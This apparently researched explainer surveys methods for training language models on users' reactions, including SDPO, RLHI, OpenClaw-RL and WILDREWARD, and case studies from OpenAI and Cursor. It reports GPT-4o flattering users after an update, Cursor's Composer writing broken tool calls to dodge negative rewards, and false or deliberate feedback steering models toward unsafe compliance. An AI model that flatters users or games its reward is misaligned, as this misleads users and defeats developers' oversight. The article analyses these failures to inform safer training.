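| GPT-4 | 75% | 78% | 79% |

An untrained model would win 50% of the time against itself, so with GPT-4 as the judge, training on praised answers gained 28 points and training on random conversations gained 25. Users' reactions helped, but most of the improvement came from imitating the chatbots in the dataset, many of which were stronger than Mistral.

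This also helps explain why Mixtral's mistakes in interpreting feedback did so little harm. It was often wrong about whether a message was feedback, but in the hand-checked sample it never confused praise with complaints. When it mistakes an ordinary message for praise, the training set gains an ordinary conversation, which is nearly as useful here as a praised one. A model that already converses well would gain less from ordinary conversations, so these mistakes would matter more.

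#### A game in which reactions are reliable

In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) got a much larger improvement without a stronger model to imitate. They paid crowdworkers to play a game with IDEFICS2-8B, an open model that reads images as well as text. Both players saw the same ten tangrams, abstract shapes that one person might call a bat and another a lowercase "w". Only the human knew which three to five were the targets. The human described them over several messages while the model selected and deselected shapes. The pair won if the model had selected exactly the targets within 20 turns.

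The researchers first trained the model on 25 games between humans. After each round of about 330 games with the model, the original IDEFICS2-8B read the logs and labelled each of the player's moves positive or negative, based on what the human wrote afterwards. The researchers then retrained the player to imitate the positive moves from all rounds so far. Over six rounds the share of games won rose from 31% to 82%, and the average game shortened from 8.9 turns to 6.7. People might simply have learned to describe the shapes better, so the researchers brought back the first version of the player alongside the last one. It won 33% of its games. (Pairs of humans won all of theirs.)

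The game made people's reactions unusually informative. The human knew the right answer, unlike someone asking a tax question, and saw each move immediately. Each reaction also concerned a small step, so the target of an objection was fairly clear. A wrong selection would lose the game unless the human corrected it, so the lack of a correction suggested that the selection was right. The instructions to the labelling model therefore treated moving on to the next shape as approval. The same instruction would be much riskier in an ordinary chat.

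The player also had little opportunity to flatter the human, because it could only issue commands such as "Deselect E select F". It couldn't give compliments or confident explanations, so the obvious way to please the human was to pick the right shapes.

Here the interpreter was a copy of the model that was failing at the game. This can work because understanding "no, undo that" is much easier than recognising a bat in a tangram. Annotators checked a sample and found that over 90% of the moves labelled positive had drawn a positive or neutral reaction. The copy's weights stayed fixed, so training the player could not make the labels more lenient.

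Chen and colleagues found that training on both positive and negative moves worked worse than imitating the positive moves alone. They tried two methods, KTO and reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a positive move and −0.1 for a negative one. The KTO player began to issue meaningless commands such as "Deselect select". Their explanation is that ruling out one move still leaves a great many others. They suspect that KTO works poorly over repeated rounds of training, so the result may not apply to a single round. They also say that the player's skill does not carry over to other tasks, and that it probably got worse at them.

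### Predicting the reaction

Instead of waiting for a user to react, a developer can ask a language model how likely various reactions are. Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal*, wrote lists of favourable and unfavourable replies about three qualities of an answer: whether it showed understanding, was engaging and followed instructions. "That makes perfect sense!" is on one of the favourable lists, and "You didn't adhere to my instructions" is on an unfavourable one. For each quality, the score of answer y to prompt x is

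average of log p(favourable reply | x, y) − average of log p(unfavourable reply | x, y)

where p is the probability that the language model gives to the user's saying exactly those words next. The reward is the mean of the three scores. A score of 3 means, roughly, that a typical favourable reply is 20 times as probable as an unfavourable one.

The formula is more accurate with both halves. Using probabilities from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the score picked the preferred answer 66.4% of the time, averaged over eight sets of comparisons. With only one kind of reply, accuracy fell to between 55% and 58%. One likely reason is that some answers make any short reply more probable, and the subtraction removes that effect. ArmoRM, a reward model trained on about a million comparisons, averaged 76.3% over the seven sets that Zhang and colleagues included for it.

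Zhang and colleagues then had each model write several answers to 100,000 prompts, paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, and trained the model on these pairs. DPO raised Llama-3's win rate against a version of GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval benchmark from 28.7% to 33.2%, and KTO raised it to 30.6%. The same procedure lowered Qwen2-7B-Instruct's win rate from 29.7% to 28.8% with DPO and to 26.2% with KTO, although Qwen2 improved on a different benchmark. Results were better for both models after the researchers fine-tuned the scoring model on 100,000 written critiques, which GPT-3.5 had reworded to sound as if users had written them.

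No users reacted to the answers in these experiments. The interpreter is a model that predicts what users would say, based on the text it was trained on, so an error it can't recognise is unlikely to raise the probability it gives to a complaint. It may also have learned that people tend to thank a friendly assistant, whether or not the answer is right. When a model scores its own answers, as Llama-3 did here, the reward is self-generated. A policy could probably also learn to use phrases that make thanks more likely without improving its answers, but the experiments weren't designed to detect this.

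### A reward model trained on real reactions

A label on a follow-up applies only to the answer the user saw. A reward model trained on many such labels can score new answers that nobody has reacted to, including several answers to one prompt, as DPO requires. Peng and colleagues trained such a model, WILDREWARD, on conversations from WildChat.

They had gpt-oss-120b sort follow-ups into five levels: explicit rejection, error correction, neutral, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. If a neutral follow-up came within two turns of a positive one on a similar topic, they relabelled it as positive, which added about 12,300 examples. They checked 20 of these by hand and agreed with 90%. They also had gpt-oss-120b look for the unjustified complaints about refusals described earlier, and corrected those labels. They then discarded the remaining neutral cases, which left 186,000 examples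 on a scale from 1 to 4.

The reward model learns to answer three yes-or-no questions about each answer: whether the user's reaction will be above level 1, above level 2 and above level 3. The loss for each question is −log of the probability given to the correct response, and training adds up the three losses. The reward is

R = 1 + P(above 1) + P(above 2) + P(above 3)

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, for example, the reward is 2.6.

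Peng and colleagues' most debatable choice is to count "positive engagement", such as a relevant follow-up question, as mild approval because it suggests interest. Their figures imply that around 55,000 of the examples are positive. Explicit thanks are so rare that most of these must be engagement or relabelled neutral messages. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues class requests for clarification as negative feedback, so a question like "Is it really that simple?" could raise an answer's reward in one system and lower it in the other. Rewarding engagement is also worryingly similar to the rule that made BlenderBot more controversial, although here the labelling model reads the message first.

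#### How well the reward model works

Peng and colleagues compared the larger version of WILDREWARD, which has 8 billion parameters, with eight conventional reward models on tests of how well they pick the better answer.

| Test | WILDREWARD-8B | Best conventional model |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 95.1 |
| RM-Bench, hard comparisons | 69.7 | 62.8 |
| PPE, human preference | 62.5 | 64.6 |
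| PPE, correctness | 65.6 | 64.4 |
| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 70.2 |

WILDREWARD's clearest advantage is on the hard comparisons in RM-Bench, which test whether a reward model can choose the factual answer despite misleading differences in style and length. This is surprising for a model trained on users' approval, and Peng and colleagues suggest that it happens because real users complain about long answers that turn out to be wrong. The base model may also contribute, since they built WILDREWARD on Qwen3, which is newer than the models underneath its competitors. They did not test this by training Qwen3 on ordinary annotators' comparisons.

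Peng and colleagues also used the reward model to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO, pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each of 20,000 prompts. When the answers all came from the starting model, the average score over six benchmarks rose only from 58.1 to 58.6. When the policy wrote fresh answers as it trained, the average reached 62.6. The use of fresh answers probably explains most of the larger gain, though each pair was also chosen from eight candidates instead of four. The same procedure with ArmoRM as the reward model reached 60.4. The largest gains were on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which Peng and colleagues treat as proxies for human preference, but accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems also rose, from 83.6% to 87.9%.

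The labelling model can misread a user's message, and the reward model can learn the wrong pattern even from correct labels. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes an example of the second error, in a reward model trained to predict which of Meta AI's messages would get a "love" reaction. The reactions came from real users, and some were to factual answers that seemed correct. But the reward model gave high scores to warm farewells and was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so the researchers considered it useful only for improving tone or style. WILDREWARD probably avoids some of this problem because most of its examples are complaints, many of which point to a specific error, but its training reduces each complaint to a number from 1 to 4 and discards any correction the user wrote.

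## Can a model learn from what a reply says, and not only from its tone?

If a user gives "YES, water is wet." a thumbs-down, the developer learns only that the user disliked something about it. The reply "I said YES or NO only" is more useful because it shows that the YES was fine and the rest was unwanted. Reducing that reply to a score loses this information. KTO would make the whole answer less likely, including the YES, and DPO can't use the complaint until someone supplies a better answer.

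Three recent methods use the content of the reply. A model can write a better answer once the user's complaint is in its prompt, and all three methods try to train that improvement into its weights.

### Rewriting the answer

Jin and colleagues call their approach reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). In the most direct version, the model writes the missing better answer itself. When a user's follow-up looks like a second attempt with feedback, the model receives the follow-up and an instruction to revise its previous answer. It is also told not to mention the feedback, not to make the answer much longer unless the user wants that, and to keep to safety guidelines even if the user suggests otherwise. DPO then trains the model to prefer the rewrite to the original. The prompt used in this training leaves out the feedback, so the model has to learn to give the better answer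 without it.

The prompt contains the user's persona, the short summary of their past preferences. In principle this deals with the vegan pasta problem, because the model can learn to give vegan recipes only to users whose personas mention veganism.

Jin and colleagues wanted to avoid training a Llama model on GPT's writing, so they kept only the users' messages from WildChat and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write new answers. The users' complaints were about ChatGPT's original answers, so some of them presumably don't fit the new ones.

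This may be one reason why filtering mattered so much. The scores came from an existing reward model, Athene-RM-8B, which was given the persona. The researchers discarded rewrites that scored below the originals. They also dropped pairs in which the rejected answer was short or scored very badly, or in which the two scores were far apart, mostly because they take these as signs of a poor prompt. The length rule alone would have removed the YES/NO example. On standard benchmarks, training gained 17.7 points with filtering and 3.3 without it, so filtering accounted for most of the improvement, as it did in the user-based evaluation. These ablation figures don't quite match the main results below.

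| Training | User-based evaluation | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| Answers rewritten from scratch | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Answers rewritten using the follow-up | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| Reward model without persona | 47.9 | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| Reward model with persona | 51.3 | 77.9 | 64.3 |

In the user-based evaluation, OpenAI's o3 model compared each answer with ChatGPT's original one, taking the user's persona into account. The most informative comparison is with answers that Llama rewrote without access to its old answer or the follow-up. On the two benchmarks, using the follow-up added about one point or less to gains of roughly 14 and 29 points. Nearly all of the benchmark improvement therefore came from something other than what users said, most likely the reward model's filtering. The follow-ups contributed more in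 the user-based evaluation, where they accounted for 5.7 of the 19.5 points gained. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that rewrites capture what the complaining user wanted but aren't better answers for people in general.

The highest AlpacaEval score, 77.9%, comes from a variant that doesn't use replies to particular answers. Llama wrote 64 answers to each prompt, Athene scored them given the user's persona, and DPO trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Apart from the prompts, users contributed only the persona, and without it the score was still 77.0%. The 77.9% is therefore mostly evidence that Athene scores answers much as AlpacaEval's judge does. The persona helped more when o3 judged how well answers suited the individual user, raising the win rate from 52.7% to 61.0%.

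Ten people also compared answers for 50 conversation turns each. Compared with the untrained Llama, they preferred the model trained on rewrites 72.6% of the time and the reward-model variant 74.0% of the time.

#### Simulated users who are right about the error

Jin and colleagues also wanted to test reasoning, but no public dataset contained real people correcting a model's work on difficult problems. They simulated such corrections using PRM800K, a collection of model-written solutions to mathematics problems in which people had marked each step as right or wrong. For 10,000 flawed solutions, a simulated user pointed to the first bad step with comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error", but never gave the right answer. Llama revised the solutions, and training on the revisions raised its average accuracy over four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. The largest gain,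 from 26.3% to 33.1%, was on GPQA, a set of advanced science questions, although the training conversations contained only mathematics.

These benchmarks have fixed right answers, so this is better evidence of real improvement than a judge's preference. But the simulated user knew where the error was because human annotators had already checked the solution, so the feedback in effect came from an external judge. Someone who could reliably find the first wrong step in a difficult proof would need the model's help less. Jin and colleagues also don't report a comparison with solutions rewritten without the comment, so it isn't clear how much knowing the error's location helped beyond knowing that the original was flawed.

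### Learning in hindsight, token by token

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* proposes self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), which needs no rewrite and no reward model. Distillation normally means training one model to imitate another's probabilities. SDPO instead trains a model to imitate the probabilities it would produce if it had already seen the user's reply.

Write x for the conversation up to the answer, y for the answer and o for the follow-up. The model goes over the answer twice without writing anything new. The first time it sees only x. The second time it also sees o, with a note saying that this is a future user message and should guide the answer. The researchers call the model in this second condition the hindsight policy. Each token of the original answer then gets an advantage, a number that determines how strongly training pushes the token's probability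 up or down:

Aᵢ = log p(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) − log p(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)

A token's advantage is positive if the token becomes more likely once the reply is in the model's context, and negative if it becomes less likely. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage.

The formula follows from the aim of making the policy match the hindsight policy. At a given position in the answer, let π(v) be the probability of token v without the follow-up and h(v) its probability with it. The distance to reduce is the KL divergence defined earlier, KL(π ‖ h). Hold h fixed and ask how this changes as the weights change. The gradient is

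−Σ π(v) · A(v) · ∇ log π(v), where A(v) = log h(v) − log π(v)

The calculation also produces a term for the change in total probability, which is zero because the total is always one. Moving against this gradient raises the probabilities of tokens with positive advantages and lowers those of tokens with negative ones. The sum covers every token in the vocabulary, but the researchers simplified it by using only the token that appears in the answer. This gives the right gradient on average when the model wrote the answer itself.

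#### The YES/NO example

Suppose the model answers "YES, water is wet." and the user complains. The probabilities below are invented for illustration. The last column shows what would happen if a thumbs-down gave the whole answer a score of −1.

| Token | Probability without the complaint | Probability with the complaint | SDPO advantage | Thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.60 | 0.80 | +0.29 | −1 |
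| , | 0.70 | 0.05 | −2.64 | −1 |
| water | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.41 | −1 |
| is | 0.98 | 0.95 | −0.03 | −1 |
| wet | 0.97 | 0.93 | −0.04 | −1 |
| . | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 | −1 |

SDPO penalizes the comma most, because the model could have stopped there. It barely penalizes "is" and "wet", even though they are part of the unwanted sentence, because they are the obvious continuation after "YES, water" whether or not the user has complained. The thumbs-down penalizes YES as much as the comma, while SDPO makes YES more likely.

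The method also doesn't need a separate detector to filter out replies that contain no feedback. In one of the researchers' examples, the user receives a draft email and then asks for 27 × 4. The question doesn't change what a good email would look like, so the advantages are close to zero throughout. The researchers did see slightly positive advantages after some changes of subject, so SDPO can weakly reinforce an answer that the user didn't comment on.

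#### Results on real conversations

The researchers trained four models on 14,000 conversations containing about 50,000 follow-ups. The conversations came from a subset of WildChat that other researchers had filtered for signs of feedback. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers, so the data were not on-policy, meaning that each model learned from complaints about another model's mistakes.

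| Model | AlpacaEval | IFEval | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Olmo3-7B (fine-tuned) | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B (after DPO) | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

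Qwen3-8B improved on every test. Qwen3-4B made by far the largest gain on AlpacaEval, but its scores fell on Arena-Hard's mathematics and coding prompts. The researchers also used Qwen3-4B to choose the learning rate, so its result may be somewhat inflated. The Olmo models' scores barely changed on most tests. The researchers suggest that SDPO works best when the starting model is good at interpreting follow-ups, since a model can't learn from a complaint it can't interpret.

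Of these tests, the closest to the YES/NO example is IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions. Scores on it rose by 0.2 to 1.3 points. Scores on MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge using questions with fixed answers, changed by less than a point for every model. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores. Overall, the results suggest that the method does little harm and modestly improves how well answers suit their readers, but there is little sign so far that the models became more accurate.

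Imitation of the GPT answers can't explain the gains here, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. Imitation could explain the gains when Mistral learned from praised answers.

The researchers then repeated the training of Qwen3-8B on 14,000 conversations chosen at random from WildChat, without filtering for feedback. About half of the gains on AlpacaEval and IFEval remained, with scores of 50.7 and 84.5. The score on hard prompts fell to 13.4, slightly below its level before training. SDPO seems to depend much less on filtering than RLHI does, though its gains were also smaller to begin with.

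#### Adapting to one user

SDPO had much larger effects when the model had a single user with fixed tastes. Qwen3-4B wrote summaries for a user, simulated by Qwen3-8B, who wanted concise, casual and beginner-friendly text. The trained model's summaries beat the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95% of the time after 200. The trained model did as well as or better than the original model with the user's preferences written into its prompt. When the researchers reversed the preferences after 250 interactions, the model dropped its new style and learned the opposite one. In another test, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences in sequence, such as avoiding emojis and cutting filler praise, and kept the earlier ones.

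The simulated users didn't have to be right about anything, because their instructions were to react only to the qualities in their profile. The judge, played by the same model as the user, had instructions to ignore factual correctness. The results show that training on replies alone can quickly teach a model a preference. They also suggest that a model would learn a bad preference just as quickly.

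#### Does SDPO maximise what the user wants?

The researchers offer a theoretical reason to expect good results: under certain assumptions, SDPO maximises the user's latent reward, meaning how much the user values an answer, whether or not they ever say so. Let r(x, y, o) be the value of the exchange when answer y draws reply o, and let r(x, y) be its average over the replies the user might give. The first assumption is that users tend to choose replies with high value:

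p(o | x, y) ∝ p(o | x) · exp( r(x, y, o) )

The second is that the hindsight policy behaves like a perfect Bayesian reasoner who sees the reply and infers which answer came before it:

π(y | x, o) ∝ π(y | x) · p(o | x, y)

The average advantage of a whole answer is then r(x, y) − log Z(x, y), where Z is a normalising term.

The researchers rightly call these assumptions "clearly idealized". Z cancelled in DPO because it was the same for both answers, but here it depends on the answer, so the answer with the highest advantage need not be the one the user values most. The Bayesian assumption also predicts the opposite of what happens in the YES/NO example. Anyone who writes "I said YES or NO only" has almost certainly just received a longer answer, so a Bayesian reasoner who saw the complaint would think the full sentence more likely. SDPO makes it less likely because the model follows its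 prompt and treats the complaint as an instruction. This is sensible, but it means the case for SDPO rests on the experiments rather than the theorem.

### Learning while the assistant is in use

Real replies often mix a correction with other material, such as a new question. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate model to extract the useful part first. They built their system around OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can work with files and programs on its user's computer. The system answers requests, judges answers and updates weights at the same time, so the assistant can keep working while it trains.

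The judging model reads each answer together with whatever came next, which may be a user's reply or the output of a program. It looks for two kinds of signal:

- An evaluative signal is a score of +1, 0 or −1 for how well the answer did.
- A directive signal is a hint of one to three sentences about what the answer should have done differently. If a user writes "you should have checked the file first", the hint might be to read the file before editing it.

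The system adds the hint to the original prompt and computes the same difference of logarithms as SDPO. In the first version of the paper, each token's advantage is the sum of the two signals:

Aᵢ = r + log p(yᵢ | x, hint, earlier tokens) − log p(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)

In the YES/NO example, adding a score of −1 would change the advantage of YES from +0.29 to −0.71, so the sum reintroduces some of the crudeness of a thumbs-down. But it also lets the model learn from the many replies that show displeasure without explaining it.

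Wang and colleagues designed the system for live use, but they tested personalisation on simulated users. One was a student who wanted homework help that didn't look AI-written, and another was a teacher who wanted specific and friendly comments on homework. The assistant ran on Qwen3-4B, and its weights changed after every 16 training samples, with no KL penalty to keep its outputs close to the starting model's. The language model that played the users also scored how well the assistant's first attempts on 36 school mathematics problems suited them. The starting score was 0.17.

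| Signal used | After 8 updates | After 16 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Hints only | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Both | 0.76 | 0.81 |

Hints took longer to have an effect because fewer replies contained one. Poor hints can also make training unstable, so a revised version of the paper adds two safeguards. The system picks, from several candidate hints, the one that least changes the model's set of most likely next tokens. It also limits how strongly a hint can influence any one token.

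The examples show what the assistant learned. Before training, its comment on one pupil's homework read "Correct answer: 189 hours." After training, its comment on the same work ran to several paragraphs, used emojis and called the work brilliant. The simulated teacher had asked for roughly this, but it has nothing to do with whether the assistant marks homework correctly.

### What happens when the user is wrong?

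All of these methods assume that the model answers better after reading the user's reply. There is good evidence for this when the correction is true. In the planted-error experiment from *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), both models repaired more errors when a complaint explained the correction. The assumption is also safe for complaints about format or tone, because users know what they wanted, but it is less safe for complaints about facts, because users can be wrong about them.

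Suppose a user in Britain asks when their online tax return is due. The model correctly answers 31 January, and the user replies, "No, it's 5 April." This is an easy mistake, since 5 April is the last day of the tax year. Before the reply, the model gave the word "January" a probability of 0.90. If the reply has little effect, the probability in hindsight might be 0.80, and SDPO gives the word an advantage of −0.12. If the reply has a large effect and the probability drops to 0.20, the advantage is −1.50. Either way, training makes the right answer less likely for everyone who asks, because the formula measures how far the reply moved the model and has no term for whether the reply was true.

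The other methods have the same weakness at different points:

- In RLHI, the model would probably rewrite the answer with the wrong date. The instruction to revise warns it about unsafe suggestions but not about false ones. The pair would then go through the filter, which would help only if the reward model scored the right date higher.
- In OpenClaw-RL, the judging model's instructions say that a request for a correction always counts against the answer, so the score would be −1. The hint would probably contain the wrong date. The judging model sees only the answer and the reply, without the user's original question, and its instructions never ask it to check whether the user is right.

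Averaging over many users won't help if 5 April is a common misconception, because the false corrections all push in the same direction. SDPO might make the problem worse over time, because the model being trained also supplies the hindsight probabilities. Once it assigns January a lower probability, the next false correction will probably move it further.

The experiments don't show how often this happens. WildChat must contain some false corrections, but the researchers didn't separate them, and the simulated users were either right about the error or stating a preference.

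#### Even a correct solution is not always a good guide

The closest available test is in mathematics. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, studied a version of self-distillation in which the extra text is a worked solution instead of a user's reply. They gave unfinished solutions containing an error to Qwen3 models of three sizes and measured how often each model still reached a valid solution.

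| Model | Problem only | With a solution to a different problem | With the right solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.5% | 41.5% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0% | 51.0% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0% | 53.5% | 88.5% |

The right solution helped the models a great deal, as the shared assumption predicts, but a solution to a different problem made them do worse than no help at all. Reading the wrong material can therefore hurt a model's performance, though an unrelated solution isn't the same as a confident false correction. The result also suggests that the near-zero advantages for irrelevant messages in the SDPO examples may not hold when the irrelevant text looks like help.

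Qiu and Agarwal then asked the models whether unfinished solutions were correct so far. Even when given the correct solution, the models flagged only 13% to 25.5% of the unfinished ones that contained an error, though they could use it to reach the answer. This matters for SDPO, whose main attraction is that it attributes errors to the right tokens. Finding the bad step in a page of algebra is harder than finding the unwanted comma in "YES, water is wet." When the researchers used the models' token probabilities to choose between possible next steps, seeing the correct solution reliably improved the choice only for the smallest model.

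The training results were no more encouraging. Qwen3 can write out its reasoning before it answers, and the biggest gains came when a copy that did this taught a copy that didn't. Teachers that saw only the problem did as well as those that also saw the solution, or better. After 100 updates, their students scored 1.4, 15.2 and 8.6 points higher for the three model sizes, though the 1.4-point difference could be chance. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the teacher's extra reasoning. A user's complaint is shorter and often simpler than a worked solution, so these findings may not fully apply to SDPO, but they are a reason to compare it with the same training without the user's follow-up.

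#### Deliberate manipulation

Some users will give false feedback on purpose. The SDPO paper acknowledges that the method "does not by itself distinguish between benign and adversarial learning signals", and that users could exploit continual personalisation to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour. Even well-meant feedback can make a model less safe. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) found that repeatedly self-distilling Qwen3-14B on a simulated user's praise for refusing harmful requests raised its compliance with such requests from 31% to as much as 55%.

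The SDPO researchers suggest adding principles to the hindsight prompt on how to interpret feedback. That could help with requests to break a rule, because the rule can be written down in advance. It would help less with the tax deadline, where the model would need to be surer of the date than the user is. Wang and colleagues warn that misleading corrections may poison a model that learns from them directly, and call for stronger filtering of the training data. For factual corrections, the filter would have to check the claim against a source such as the tax authority's website, rather than rely on the user's confidence and the model's willingness to agree.

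## What happened when companies trained on live users?

Most of the experiments so far used old logs or simulated users. OpenAI and Cursor, which makes a code editor, have both described training on reactions from people using their products. Researchers at the online retailer JD.com and Renmin University have also trained a shopping assistant on logs from a live service. Nearly all the figures come from the companies themselves or from people working with them.

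### OpenAI's update to GPT-4o

GPT-4o was the main model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update to the model on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, so it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before every conversation) that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

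OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and their relative weights shape the result. The update changed how the model used feedback, memory and fresher data, including by adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy. It believed the combined changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so they probably amplified the shift, but OpenAI's account doesn't support blaming them alone.

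Some invented numbers show how two harmless changes can do harm together. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering answer 0.7, while users' ratings give them 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up a share w of the total reward, the frank answer leads by

0.3 · (1 − w) − 0.3 · w = 0.3 − 0.6w

A change that raises w from 0 to 0.3 leaves the frank answer ahead by 0.12, so the change passes a test for flattery. A second change of the same size would also pass if OpenAI tested it separately. With both changes, w is 0.6 and the flattering answer leads by 0.06. OpenAI didn't give the real weights, so this example shows only that its explanation is possible.

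Interconnects, Nathan Lambert's newsletter on AI training, suggests that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. A paid annotator has no particular reason to prefer an answer that praises someone else's business plan.

#### Why OpenAI released the update anyway

OpenAI had run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. These users seemed to like it. But such tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, which overlap heavily with the new reward. A model trained to get more thumbs-up should do well on a test that counts them, even if its answers are no better. The results of OpenAI's other automatic tests also looked good, but none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy.

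Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had reacted well to it, and later said that decision was "the wrong call".

Accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a New York Times investigation. It reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found the update too sycophantic, but that management approved it because users came back more often. The Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. On either account, people who weren't users warned OpenAI, and it gave their warning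 less weight than the A/B test. The Decoder adds that the version OpenAI restored also had problems with sycophancy, so the update seems to have made an existing fault much worse.

#### What OpenAI did next

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. A few days later it promised to add tests for sycophancy, to take hands-on testing more seriously, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early.

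By August, OpenAI had "changed how we use feedback", according to its *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), which did not say how. The company was also trying to measure long-term usefulness. It still tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, and treated their return as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. If the Times is right, the sycophantic version did well on that measure.

The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training. On a fixed set of conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. OpenAI doesn't say who or what assigned the scores in training. If the same grader also produced the test results, some of the improvement could come from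 the model learning what that grader counts as sycophancy. Some outside support comes from a study by researchers at City University of New York and King's College London, which found the later GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

OpenAI also continued to learn from users. GPT-5 included a router, a component that selects which model answers each question, and OpenAI trained it continuously on signals such as when users switched models, which answers they preferred, and the measured correctness of answers.

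A small error in one reward can affect more than the behaviour it was meant to train. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. OpenAI eventually found that a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The company had applied this reward only when training that personality, but the habit spread to the others. It then reused some of the model's answers as training examples, which made the habit stronger. GPT-5.5 had the habit too, because its training had started before anyone found the cause. This reward didn't come from users' ratings, but a preference learned from those ratings could spread the same way, and flattery is much harder to count than uses of a single word.

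### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor also trains on users' reactions, and much faster. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor described the method in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* in March 2026. Composer is Cursor's coding model, which can edit a user's files and run commands. The company collects billions of tokens from people's work with the current version, turns their reactions into rewards, and updates all the model's weights. It then tests the new version on benchmarks, including its own CursorBench, and releases it if scores haven't dropped significantly. The cycle takes about five hours.

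The speed keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. Jackson and colleagues say that the signal is still noisy, so each update needs a large batch of data, and that older data would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Live feedback is only part of how Cursor trains its models. For the later Composer 2, the company continued pretraining an open model, Kimi K2.5, and then ran large-scale reinforcement learning in a close imitation of the Cursor editor, as Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2*. Cursor can simulate a computer fairly well, but not the person using it, and live training is supposed to fill that gap.

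In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, Cursor reports these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (how long users wait) | −10.3% |

These improvements are modest and hard to interpret. Jackson and colleagues give no starting values, sample sizes or margins of error, and don't say whether the changes are in percentage points. Users also waited less, which could have made them happier even if the code was no better.

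#### Two reward hacks

Composer reads files and runs commands by writing tool calls, which must be in the correct format. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so Composer avoided a negative reward whenever it wrote one. It learned to write broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Suppose a success earns +1, a failure earns −1, and the model has a 20% chance of succeeding at some task. A real attempt has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, while a broken call is discarded and in effect earns 0. Training therefore makes real attempts less likely, and some of the lost probability goes to broken calls, even though they are never rewarded directly. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. In this example they would earn −1, which is worse than the −0.6 expected from a real attempt.

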